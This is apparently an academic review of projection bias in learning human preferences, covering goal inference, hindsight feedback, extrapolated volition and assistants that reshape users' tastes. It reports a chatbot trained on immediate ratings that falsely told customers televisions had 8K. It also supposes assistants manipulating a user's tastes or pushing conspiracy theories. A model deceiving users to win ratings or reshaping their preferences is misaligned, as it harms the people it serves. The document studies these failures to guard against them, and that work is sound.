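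The last row illustrates the impossibility result. Without an assumption that people are roughly competent, the learner inferred goals that were useless as a guide, even with 8,000 demonstrations.

The network also planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, exact planning recovered 98.1 percent of the reward and the network about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the errors. But the exact method depended on the person making no random mistakes, and it recovered only 8.7 percent when noise was added to the same person's choices. Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the size of the loss is out of date, but better networks do not remove the need for a starting assumption.

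For projection bias, the equivalent of a task with known goals is an occasion when the assistant already knows the person's true taste. If it knows from many Thursday afternoons what she likes to eat when hungry, it can estimate her α by comparing this with what she orders in advance after lunch. It could then use that α to correct her advance orders for dinner. It could use the same α to correct her forecast of life on dialysis only if her α were the same for both, which is doubtful. Assuming near-competence is also safer for snacks than for dialysis, which healthy people seem to misjudge badly.

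### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some errors make people easier to learn from if the learner models those errors correctly. They used simulated people because nobody knows real people's true goals, so the learner's answers couldn't be checked against them.

In one simulation, a learner watches a driver merge into traffic and has to work out which of four sets of priorities she has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead makes much the same manoeuvre whatever her priorities, so the learner finds out almost nothing. A driver who plans three steps ahead overtakes by leaving the road if she cares enough about speed, and merges if she doesn't. Watching her leaves the learner about as uncertain as if it had ruled out two of the four possibilities.

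Projection bias can be informative in the same way. Suppose the learner knows that the tent buyer's α is 0.4 but not whether a day's use is worth 1.0 or 1.2 to her on average. The price is 90. Someone who forecast accurately would buy in either case, so her purchase would not show which value is right. On a dull day, when her liking is 0.5, the biased buyer thinks the tent is worth 80 and refuses it if the true average is 1.0, but thinks it is worth 92 and buys it if the true average is 1.2.

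To use this information, the learner has to model the error fairly well. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could lead to worse conclusions than ignoring her behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong size was often much better than assuming noise. In the fine-day tent example, a learner that assumes an α of 0 values the tent at 120, and one that assumes 0.2 values it at 112.5, closer to the true 100. But one that assumes 0.6 values it at 75, further from the true value than if it had ignored the bias.

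Assuming the wrong type of error can be even worse. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night. They joke that it might then delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of a person must be for a learner to infer that person's goals. They prove that, in the worst case, even an arbitrarily small difference between the person and the model can lead the learner to infer badly wrong goals. But their proof depends on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes.

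They also prove a reassuring result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their goals:

expected squared error in inferred goals ≤ (2/c) × mismatch between model and behaviour

The mismatch measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's real ones, and c measures how strongly her choices depend on her goals. So a better model of her choices tightens the limit on the error.

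Hong and colleagues do not analyse a case of projection bias, but the limit can be worked out for the tent buyer. Her true value for the tent enters her choices with a weight of 1 − α, so c is proportional to (1 − α)². For the same mismatch, the limit on the squared error is 4 times as high when α is 0.5 as when α is 0, and 100 times as high when α is 0.9. When people mostly project their current tastes, even a very good model of their choices may be a poor guide to their future tastes.

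Hong and her co-authors also tested real people, which the other simulations did not. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot to one that flew like the players, its estimates of the pad's position improved. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew the right answer. The researchers also assume that a learner with the correct model could find the true goals from the data. That assumption fails for the tent buyer if every observation comes from a fine day and α is unknown.

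### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Ratings, like purchases, can depend on forecasts. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice as soon as the conversation ends has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence her guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on immediate ratings can teach a chatbot to raise false hopes. When a customer needed 8K resolution, a chatbot trained this way said that two of the three televisions had it, although none did.

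Their alternative is to collect hindsight feedback, in which the rater judges the advice after seeing its consequences. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K. The simulation does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating or lying, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

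Liang and his co-authors trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each. Language models played the customers and the raters. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the features of three products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so 1 was the best possible result. These are the results for one of the chatbots:

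| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked one of the chatbots about three products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

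| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so immediate feedback could not distinguish good advice from bad. Seeing the outcome made the difference obvious.

But these participants were wrong only about the products. The researchers told them what to want, such as 8K resolution, and those requirements did not change between purchase and delivery. The theory behind the method similarly defines a person's utility by preferences that stay fixed over time. Her state of mind can affect what she believes and does, but not how good an outcome is for her. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the simulation covers a longer period, provided that the rater judges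 the outcomes she sees by those fixed preferences, apart from random noise.

Projection bias breaks that condition. The woman who values a burger at $1 when full and $5 when hungry has an α of 0.75. She has just eaten a large lunch when a chatbot advises her to spend $3 on a burger for tonight. The simulation shows her that the burger arrived on time, tasted as promised, and found her hungry. She now knows everything that happened, but she is still full, so she values the burger at $2 and rates the advice as a mistake. The burger would have been worth $5 to her when she ate it, a gain of $2. Training on her ratings would teach the chatbot to discourage a purchase that was good for her.

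In the formula, a simulation can correct her beliefs about the option c and the later state s, but it does not change her current state s'. A vivid description of hunger might still reduce her α. An experiment could measure this by showing the same simulated evening to hungry people and full people. If full people gave lower ratings, the two-state calculation would give the α that remained after the simulation.

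Waiting for the real outcome does not entirely solve the problem. Once she has eaten the burger, she is full again, and her rating depends on how well she remembers being hungry. It would be better to ask during the first few bites. For a move to another city or a chronic illness, the right moment to ask may be years away. Liang et al. acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes, and getting used to a new life is such a process.

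### Language models as predictors of a person's tastes

The language models that acted as raters in this training had no appetite of their own to project. In principle, such a model could judge tonight's burger from a description of tonight, even if the woman has just had lunch. Its accuracy would depend on what it learned from. A model that learned mainly from healthy people's writing about how they would feel if they were ill could reproduce projection bias. One that relied on ill people's accounts of how they feel could avoid it, but any difference in how patients and healthy people use words such as "good" would affect its predictions.

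Designers would also need to decide whether the model should predict what the woman will say now about tonight's burger, which is $2 and includes her bias, or what the burger will be worth to her tonight, which is $5. Training a model to match ratings people give in advance rewards the first kind of prediction. The model could become extremely accurate at predicting those ratings without getting any better at predicting what the experiences will be worth to people.

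A researcher could use the two-state method to check a model for the bias. She would describe the same woman twice, once as full and once as hungry, and each time ask how much the woman will value a burger tonight, when she will be hungry. The two answers should be the same. If the model predicts $2 when she is described as full and $5 when she is described as hungry, and estimates that she currently values a burger at $1 when full and $5 when hungry, its predictions match those of a forecaster with an α of 0.75. The researcher would need to repeat the test with other states, since a model might predict accurately for hunger but not for dialysis.

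A personalisation system that assumes a user will want next month what she chose this month makes the same forecast as someone with an α of 1. This does no harm while her tastes are stable. But if she has just taken up running, the system will keep predicting this month's level of enthusiasm, and if she ordered running shoes because of that enthusiasm, her orders will seem to confirm the prediction.

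None of the learners built by Evans, Shah, Chan, Hong, Liang and their colleagues estimates α. Li and Zhao's *Probe* fits a distortion to each shopper, but the distortion doesn't change with her state. An assistant could collect the data itself by asking the woman once before lunch and once after about the same future meal. Suppose each answer has a random error of about 50 cents, and the assistant knows that her current tastes at those two times differ by $4. It could then estimate her α to within about 0.18 from one pair of answers, and to within about 0.06 from ten pairs. If the estimate were 0.75, give or take 0.06, and she forecast a value of $2, the true value would be between about $4.20 and $6.30.

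## Extrapolated volition and the question of which future tastes count

After an assistant corrects the woman's forecast about tonight's burger, it still has to decide whether to follow the wish she has now or the one she will have tonight. For a burger the choice hardly matters, because she would probably accept the correction if she heard it. But extrapolated volition is also meant for harder cases. Yudkowsky asks what people would want after changes that might make them very different from who they are today, and their tastes would change too.

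### What "knew more" would correct

Each clause of Yudkowsky's definition corrects a different failing. "Knew more" supplies missing facts, such as which box holds the diamond. "Thought faster" supplies time and intelligence. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" removes motives that a person disowns, such as Fred's hatred of Steve. "Had grown up farther together" adds experience and company. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, so the procedure must also model how people influence one another.

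How much the office worker will like chocolate next Thursday is a fact, like the contents of a box. If she knew it, she might change her order, as Fred would. That is a good reason to count knowledge of one's later tastes under "knew more". But tastes that change over years seem to belong with growing up.

A more mechanical description appears in a comment, evidently by Yudkowsky, on Muehlhauser and Williamson's (2013) forum essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (coherent extrapolated volition). An AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions and separates her values from her beliefs. It then replaces the beliefs in the model with its own, more accurate ones and reruns the decision. Someone who reached for a glass of bleach, thinking it was water, would now ask for water.

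Whether this removes projection bias depends on whether the model treats her taste forecasts as beliefs or values. If "tonight's burger will be worth $2 to me" is one of her beliefs, the AI replaces the $2 with $5. If the model stores the $2 as a value, the AI treats her mistake as part of what she cares about. Her choices alone aren't enough to determine which it is, because of the impossibility result for inferring goals from behaviour.

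If the AI treats the forecast as a belief, α drops out of the extrapolation. The AI asks what the woman would want, with her present values, if she knew the burger would be worth $5 to her tonight. She might ask for the burger, or she might say she is trying to eat less and would rather not have it in the house.

Uncorrected forecasts could do more damage in the collective version. Yudkowsky gives most influence to wishes that many people hold strongly and without contradicting themselves, and a bias that pushes everyone in the same direction produces that kind of agreement. Healthy people tend to expect life on dialysis to be miserable, and they vastly outnumber patients, so an extrapolation that kept their forecasts would include a strong consensus about kidney failure among people who have never had it. Errors from passing states such as hunger should do less harm, since at any hour some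 people are hungry and others are full.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and expects to replace them with something better. One of these, spread, is uncertainty about the result, such as a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana. A biased forecast can have very little spread. If the extrapolated woman predicts without hesitation that a burger will be worth $2 to her tonight, the procedure will give a wrong result with little spread.

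Yudkowsky uses "muddle" to mean self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana tomorrow if she got one but would complain indignantly if she didn't. Projection bias can look like muddle. A woman who refuses a burger at two o'clock and longs for one at eight seems to contradict herself, but if she had known at two how hungry she would be, she might have ordered it. Her preferences are muddled only if they still conflict when she predicts her hunger correctly.

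Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. She would readily agree to a short-distance wish, such as the corrected burger order, after hearing the explanation. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument, and she would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helper should extrapolate a person's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky allows an AI acting for humanity to extrapolate further, but he gives distant wishes less weight, and much less when they call for action than when they call for restraint. For example, he imagines a distant future self that has an 80 percent chance of valuing cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. That may be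 a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

The same asymmetry could guide an assistant that predicts a change of taste. If a woman will probably come to love the sea in twenty years, the assistant has little reason to move her to the coast now, but it might warn her before she sells the family cottage there. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky came to see these rules mainly as rules for a society living under such a system, and thought that building them into the system's starting design might make improvement too hard.

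### Asking today's person or simulating the later one

To find out what someone would want later, a designer could give her more facts now and ask her to predict, or could simulate the changes she will go through and ask the person who results. In answer to a reader's question, Yudkowsky describes an ideal that includes both. He would insert new knowledge, have the person think for a year, and see what her opinion was after fifty years of growing up. The year of thinking leaves her tastes roughly the same, but the fifty years could change them completely.

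Trott's simpler proposal, in the forum post *Alignment*, is to tell an AI to do what a chosen person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully for a while. This extrapolates only her thinking, so however carefully she thinks, she is still predicting her later tastes from her present state.

An invented example shows how the two procedures differ. An evening alone is worth 0 to a woman today, and its value to her rises by one unit a year, so in ten years it will be worth 10. Her α is 0.4.

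| Procedure | Value found for year ten |
|---|---|
| Ask today's woman to predict it | 6 |
| Simulate her correctly up to year nine, then ask her to predict the last year | 9.6 |
| Simulate her one year at a time, moving her only as far as she predicts | 6 |
| Simulate her correctly up to year ten and ask what she likes | 10 |

The woman today foresees 60 percent of a 10-unit change in her taste, so she predicts a change of 6. Ten yearly forecasts, each starting from her true taste the year before, would end at 9.6, because the last starts at 9 and adds 0.6. But the designers can start it at 9 only if they already know how her taste will change, in which case they could add the tenth unit themselves. Without that knowledge, they would have to move the simulated woman by her own predictions. If her taste would really rise by one unit a year from any starting point, each prediction would add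 0.6, and ten would again total 6.

An imperfect model of the change can still be more accurate than her forecast. If the designers estimate that her taste rises by between 0.6 and 1.4 units a year, their simulation will end closer to 10 than her forecast did. They could base that estimate on the tastes of older people, though such records have problems of memory and selection. A model based on what young people expect of old age could easily end near 6.

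Yudkowsky also wants to extrapolate in steps, for a different reason. A person can't say what she would mean by wisdom if she were wiser, but she can say what she would mean by it if she knew more, and the procedure can then ask that better-informed self the same question. Each self can check the previous one's reasoning, but reasoning doesn't produce changes such as hunger or ageing, so the designers need an outside model of how her states change and how those states affect her tastes.

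Even an accurately simulated older self may give poor advice about the years in between. In year three, an evening alone will be worth 3 to the woman. If her older self looks back from year ten with the same α, she will value it at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8. The woman today would predict 1.8, which is closer to 3.

Yudkowsky also worries that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Designers could avoid this by keeping simulations too simple to feel anything, but he worries that this could bias the results. For tastes, leaving out the feeling of hunger might also remove its effect on what the person wants. He thinks the wishes of a whole population may be easier to predict than those of one person. An AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of humanity would agree to something, without knowing how any particular person would vote.

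### Before, during and after labour

A person's wishes at different times can conflict even when she forecasts them perfectly. In Schelling's childbirth case, women decide in advance to do without anaesthesia, ask for it during labour, and afterwards regret having had it. A woman who has given birth before and foresees all of this correctly has an α of 0, but her midwife still has to decide which of her wishes to follow when she asks for the drug.

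Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred gets the empty box. All four favour box B, so Fred's case never forces a choice between them. For the woman in labour, they disagree:

| What would count as a mistake | What it favours in labour |
|---|---|
| She feels worse as a result | Anaesthesia |
| She looks back and wishes for the other option | No anaesthesia |
| It is not what she was really asking for when she made her plan | No anaesthesia |
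| She would have chosen differently if she had known the facts | No anaesthesia, since she knew them |

Counting these as three votes to one would be a mistake, because they were meant as different ways of describing a single problem.

Loewenstein and colleagues' model gives no clear answer either. In the model, the value of pain relief depends on her taste during labour, but she also lives afterwards with having given birth in one way or the other. Their sum over dates would add a few hours of pain to years of satisfaction or regret. Valuing each moment by her taste at that moment is a reasonable rule, but no measurement of α could establish it.

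Letting the last self decide has a worse result. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, recalls that his wife had their first child after two hours on sodium pentothal. A drug that did nothing for the pain but erased all memory of it would leave the mother content the next morning, although she had felt all of the pain. A procedure that consulted only her later self would rate this drug as highly as a real anaesthetic.

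Schelling suggests in the same essay that a human brain may be able to represent more than one "person". If so, the midwife faces something like a dispute between people. Better forecasts would let each understand what the others want, but they could still disagree.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

Railton holds that a person should defer to a version of herself who knows everything relevant. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how philosophers arrived at this view. What a fully informed person would want for herself is not always what her actual self needs. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone going to the cinema who would benefit from looking up the times, though her informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. So Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want.

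In the definition that Shemmer quotes, the informed self, who acts as an adviser, sees the person's situation fully and vividly and is free of cognitive error. Projection bias is a cognitive error, so the adviser doesn't have it. The view is attractive because the adviser corrects a person's mistakes while starting from that person's own concerns. But a designer can't remove projection bias from a simulated adviser by stipulating that the adviser lacks it, because the adviser would have whatever degree of bias (α) the simulation produced.

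An adviser can know how labour feels, and how the woman will feel in ten years, without knowing which feeling to favour. Shemmer asks what standard the adviser should use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that reveals what suits John. Similarly, what the adviser wants the woman to do might only reveal something about the adviser.

The adviser could adjust her own tastes to fit the woman's circumstances. If she had a trained palate, for example, she would not recommend expensive wine to someone who would barely notice the difference. But to make that adjustment, she needs some idea of what is good for the woman, which is what the theory was meant to define. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent is circular for the same reason.

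Shemmer looks for a weaker requirement, that the advice at least be reasonable and that someone the actual person has good reason to trust be able to see why it is justified. He imagines an adviser who has gone through a religious conversion that the evidence allowed but did not require. The adviser wants the actual person to convert too, though it would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert on that basis. Shemmer thinks Railton's view works only if what would be unreasonable for the actual person limits what the adviser can want for him, and that this version no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by well-being. A taste that a person acquires over ten years may be like the conversion, in that nothing she could learn today would require her to have it.

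A different objection concerns why information should matter at all. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of this debate, quotes a comparison from Enoch (2005). We keep a watch's battery charged so that the watch tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Enoch thinks philosophers similarly lose the obvious reason for insisting that a person be informed if they hold that her informed wishes make things good for her.

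The taste a person will later have is independent of her forecast of it, so it makes sense to try to make the forecast more accurate. Enoch's objection applies to the further claim that the later taste makes an option good for her.

### Whether one adviser could judge every life

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the appeal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all her possible lives. She doubts that such a view would have authority, or that anyone could occupy it. Norlin illustrates the doubt about authority with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self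 loves it.

Rosati's second doubt is about comparing lives. Someone can taste liquorice ice cream and then peach and remain much the same person. But she would have to be one kind of person to appreciate a life of close attention to others, and a very different kind to appreciate a life of contented obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no personality of her own left on which to base a preference.

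Norlin replies that this objection applies only to advisers with complete information. An adviser who knew everything the actual woman was capable of knowing might satisfy Rosati. A related worry is that such theories leave no room for asking what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) answers it in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting personal ideals as part of what already motivates someone. An adviser to the woman in labour would then have to consider both the pain and her wish to be someone who gave birth without drugs.

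In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four of his objections. One is that an informed self also changes over time, so there would be many advisers giving conflicting advice. Another is that some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may spoil a person's judgement of the next. Sobel therefore considers an adviser who lives every life in turn, with amnesia in between, and recovers all her memories at the end.

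The amnesia keeps each life from affecting how she experiences the next, but it has to end before she can compare them. She then looks back on all the lives from a state she was not in during any of them. In the terms of the formula, this state is a new s', which she may project onto every life she remembers. Sobel objects that she might be unable to judge the lives properly from that state. He adds that the process might drive her mad, or that after experiencing something close to perfection she might think her ordinary self better off dead.

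Gwern replies that much of the argument depends on requiring a judge who never makes mistakes. Campbell, in a thesis that Gwern summarises, points out that people can't compare ice creams perfectly either. Tupa, in another thesis Gwern summarises, denies that the judge has to live a life to assess it. The burger example gives Tupa some support, since an assistant that is never hungry could still learn that the burger will be worth $5 to her. But Murphy (1999) quotes a deeper worry of Sobel's, that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Hunger is one of those limitations. Someone who could no longer be hungry might know what a hungry person would pay for food but not see why food matters.

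Muehlhauser and Williamson think extrapolated volition can survive most of these problems because an AI needs only a reasonably accurate idea of what is good for a person, not a philosophical theory of what makes it good for her. They suggest a parliament, adapted from an idea of Nick Bostrom's. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade with one another.

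Trading could help the woman in labour. If the parliament has one member each for before, during and after labour, the member for labour loses a simple vote by two to one. But she may care much more than the others about the worst hour, and could win relief for that hour by giving way on something else. If every day of the woman's life had a seat, though, the one or two days of labour would be heavily outnumbered. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that members need careful selection, because if most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, choosing members at random could fill the parliament with mad ones. One reader asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept a parliament as a final answer to conflicts between them.

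The comment that seems to be Yudkowsky's addresses the worry about being better off dead. People typically feel losses two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains, and the adviser sees ordinary life as an enormous loss compared with her own position. The comment proposes converting such reactions into judgements about outcomes and giving the adviser an accurate model of how the actual person would feel. The adviser would then recognise the joy an ordinary improvement would bring that person. This is close to correcting the adviser for projection bias.

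The same comment rejects the idea that later desires always deserve satisfaction. The writer would think heroin a wonderful idea if he became addicted to it, but he doesn't want that to count now as a reason to give it to him. He would rather judge his future experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have.

Giving present values the power to reject future ones might also block people's moral progress. In his own essay, Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there.

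Bykvist takes the opposite view in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. In his view, how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while leading it. If she never leads that life, how she would have felt about it is irrelevant. This makes dialysis patients the authorities on the value of life on dialysis. It need not favour heroin, because many addicts hate their lives while craving the drug.

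### Tastes that shrink to fit

People may also come to like a life because they have given up on anything better. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox's welfare depends only on getting what he wants, he loses nothing by going without. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach. He calls preferences formed this way adaptive, and distinguishes them from preferences that come from learning. If the grapes came within reach, the fox might want them again, whereas someone who had tried them and found them sour would not.

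Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in India who had come to accept poor nutrition, unequal pay or violence as normal. Some began to protest after they met other women and learned that things could be different. If we extrapolated such a woman's preferences assuming her surroundings stayed the same, we might predict that she would be content for life, but if we took the word "together" seriously and modelled her in wider company, we might predict that she would become angry.

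Correcting projection bias could make this problem worse. A woman who accurately foresees that she will get used to an oppressive marriage has less reason to fear it. Loewenstein and colleagues' caution about paraplegia applies here too, because exaggerated fear of a bad situation can help people avoid it.

Not all adaptation is suspect. Nussbaum accepts that a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has lost nothing important. Dialysis patients can be right about how they feel and still welcome a healthy kidney, so their contentment is better evidence about daily life on dialysis than about how hard to work at preventing kidney disease. To separate good adaptation from bad, Nussbaum relies on a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as health and bodily integrity. Yudkowsky distrusts such lists, and expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at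 least three wrong. Without a list, extrapolation can identify bad adaptation only if people would reject their own resignation once they knew more.

### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some outcomes are impossible to imagine in advance. A person can't know what it is like to be a vampire before becoming one, and the change might also alter what she cares about, so enthusiastic reports from vampires don't settle whether she should become one. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this. The formula for projection bias assumes that a person foresees part of the change in her tastes, but someone facing such a choice may have no meaningful forecast for an assistant to correct.

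A woman deciding whether to have a child can use other people's experience, and an AI with records from thousands of new parents might predict her later tastes better than she could. Paul argues that relying on such evidence alone means giving up the chance to choose from her own point of view, which people want to do in their most important choices. If having a child would create the tastes that made her glad of it, she also has to ask whether those tastes can justify the choice in advance. Paul suggests deciding whether she wants to discover what the new life, and the new self, would be like. An assistant could help by describing how much the results varied among people like her.

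In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2019) treats such a choice more like a group decision. A person's past, present and future selves each have values, and she combines them in a weighted average. A past self might earn some weight because it made sacrifices that benefit her now.

Suppose a woman is thinking of moving abroad. The move is worth −2 to her now, will be worth 6 in ten years, and was worth 3 to the younger self who spent years learning the language. The table shows its total value under two sets of weights, first with an accurate forecast and then with an α of 0.4, which makes her predict a later value of 2.8 instead of 6.

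| Weights on past, present and future | Accurate forecast | Biased forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

With the second set of weights, projection bias reverses her decision. Writing w for the weight on a self, and leaving out the past, her total is

w(now) u(now) + w(later) [(1 − α) u(later) + α u(now)]
= [w(now) + α w(later)] u(now) + (1 − α) w(later) u(later)

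The bias therefore has the same effect as moving a share α of the later self's weight to the present self. In the second row, it changes the weights on the present and later selves from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.78 and 0.12. An assistant that saw only her refusal to move could not tell whether she had misjudged her later self or deliberately given it little weight. The difference matters because a misjudgment would be an error to correct, while a deliberate weighting would be her choice to make. The assistant would do better to show her an accurate forecast and then ask how much her later self should count.

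Pettigrew's approach needs a common scale on which a 6 for the later woman means as much as a 6 for the present one, and it is hard to say what would establish such a scale. The present woman also sets the weights, and her later self might set them differently.

### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Extrapolation assumes that coherent preferences remain once a person's errors are removed. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) question this in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They criticise behavioural economists for picturing a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. They argue that nobody has explained how the inner agent would form consistent preferences. For example, the arrangement of food in a cafeteria may affect whether someone fancies cake or fruit. Even with perfect information,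 attention and self-control, he could fancy different things on different days without making any mistake in his reasoning.

This criticism applies less to projection bias than to many supposed errors. In the formula, a burger can be worth more to a woman when she is hungry than when she is full, and only her forecast of its value can be mistaken. The criticism applies more to extrapolated volition, because it has to turn her tastes in many states into a single answer about what she wants. It can also apply to the formula if the value of a burger to a hungry woman depends on how the menu describes it.

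A long comment under Trott's post collects related arguments from forum critics of coherent extrapolated volition about the route a person takes. One critic, Richard Ngo, says that there is no canonical way to scale a human up, so designers have to choose which changes to make. Another, Marcello, observes that a person's mood when she hears an argument may affect whether she comes to trust it. Mood is one of the states that projection bias concerns. Two extrapolations of the same person, one starting in a good mood and one in a bad mood, might therefore end with different values. Averaging over many starting moods would help if the differences stayed small, but not if early differences grew.

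One commenter accepts that extrapolation has no single right answer but doubts that this matters much, because people would love many possible worlds compared with this one, and even one picked at random from among them would be a very good outcome. Another commenter expects extrapolation to point in a fairly steady direction at first and to split into several endpoints only when designers push it very far, so they recommend stopping well before that. Yudkowsky would leave the options open and wait where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made.

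Waiting works better for a civilisation with many good futures than for a woman in labour. Her midwife can keep an anaesthetist within call and ask her again every half hour, but she can only put off the choice about anaesthetic until the child is born.

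## When the AI system helps to shape the future tastes

Labour will change what the woman wants whatever her midwife does, but an AI assistant that talks to someone every day and chooses much of what she reads and hears can affect her later tastes. The correction for projection bias takes the later state as given, so if the assistant helps to determine that state, the corrected value depends on what the assistant does.

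Suppose a woman has no interest in opera. A season ticket costs 8 and is worth 0 to her, measured in the same units. Her assistant could spend the spring playing her arias and telling her the stories behind them, after which the ticket would be worth 10 to her. With an α of 0.4, she predicts that it would be worth 6 and turns the plan down. The assistant corrects her prediction to 10, so the plan now has a predicted gain of 2.

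The corrected forecast is accurate, but the assistant would be creating the taste that justifies the purchase. The arithmetic would be the same if the assistant worked for a casino and planned to make her love slot machines.

### Projection bias as a brake

The formula can be rearranged to show what the correction removes:

predicted taste = later taste − α × (later taste − current taste)

A biased person deducts α for every unit by which a plan would raise her taste. Here the woman deducts 4 from 10. To win her agreement at a price of 8, the assistant would have to raise the ticket's value to her above 13.3 before the correction, but only above 8 after it.

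Underestimating how much her tastes will change gives her only a little protection. It makes her as reluctant to acquire a taste for opera as for slot machines, because the effect depends only on the size of the change. An assistant can still get her agreement if it can raise the ticket's future value to 14. It can also get her agreement by changing her tastes before it asks. If a few free evenings raise the ticket's current value to 6, she predicts a future value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 and buys it.

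Because of the bias, she may even be more willing to accept a plan that would make her like something less. Suppose her friends' company is worth 10 to her now, and a year of nightly chats with the assistant would reduce that to 5, but she expects it to fall only to 7. If she wants to keep enjoying her friends' company, an accurate forecast would make her more cautious about the chats.

A designer can discourage the assistant from changing a user's tastes by adding a penalty. The assistant would forecast the user's later tastes as accurately as it can, then subtract a penalty for any change that it would cause itself. Her hunger next Thursday would carry no penalty, because the assistant does not cause it. This separates predicting how much she will like opera from deciding whether the assistant should make her like it.

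### A model with changeable tastes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time. It has states of the world, actions, probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. They add a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

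In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates a step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. Once he believes the theories, he rates being left alone at −100 and being shown more at 100. Each version of Bob also rates the steps that the other would live through. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

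They define a reward function as whatever the best available technique would learn about how a person in a given state evaluates each step, and they accept that the technique would also pick up that person's biases. The natural Bob's −100 could therefore be a considered rejection of becoming a conspiracy theorist, or it could partly reflect a failure to imagine how much he would enjoy it, and the model does not distinguish between these possibilities.

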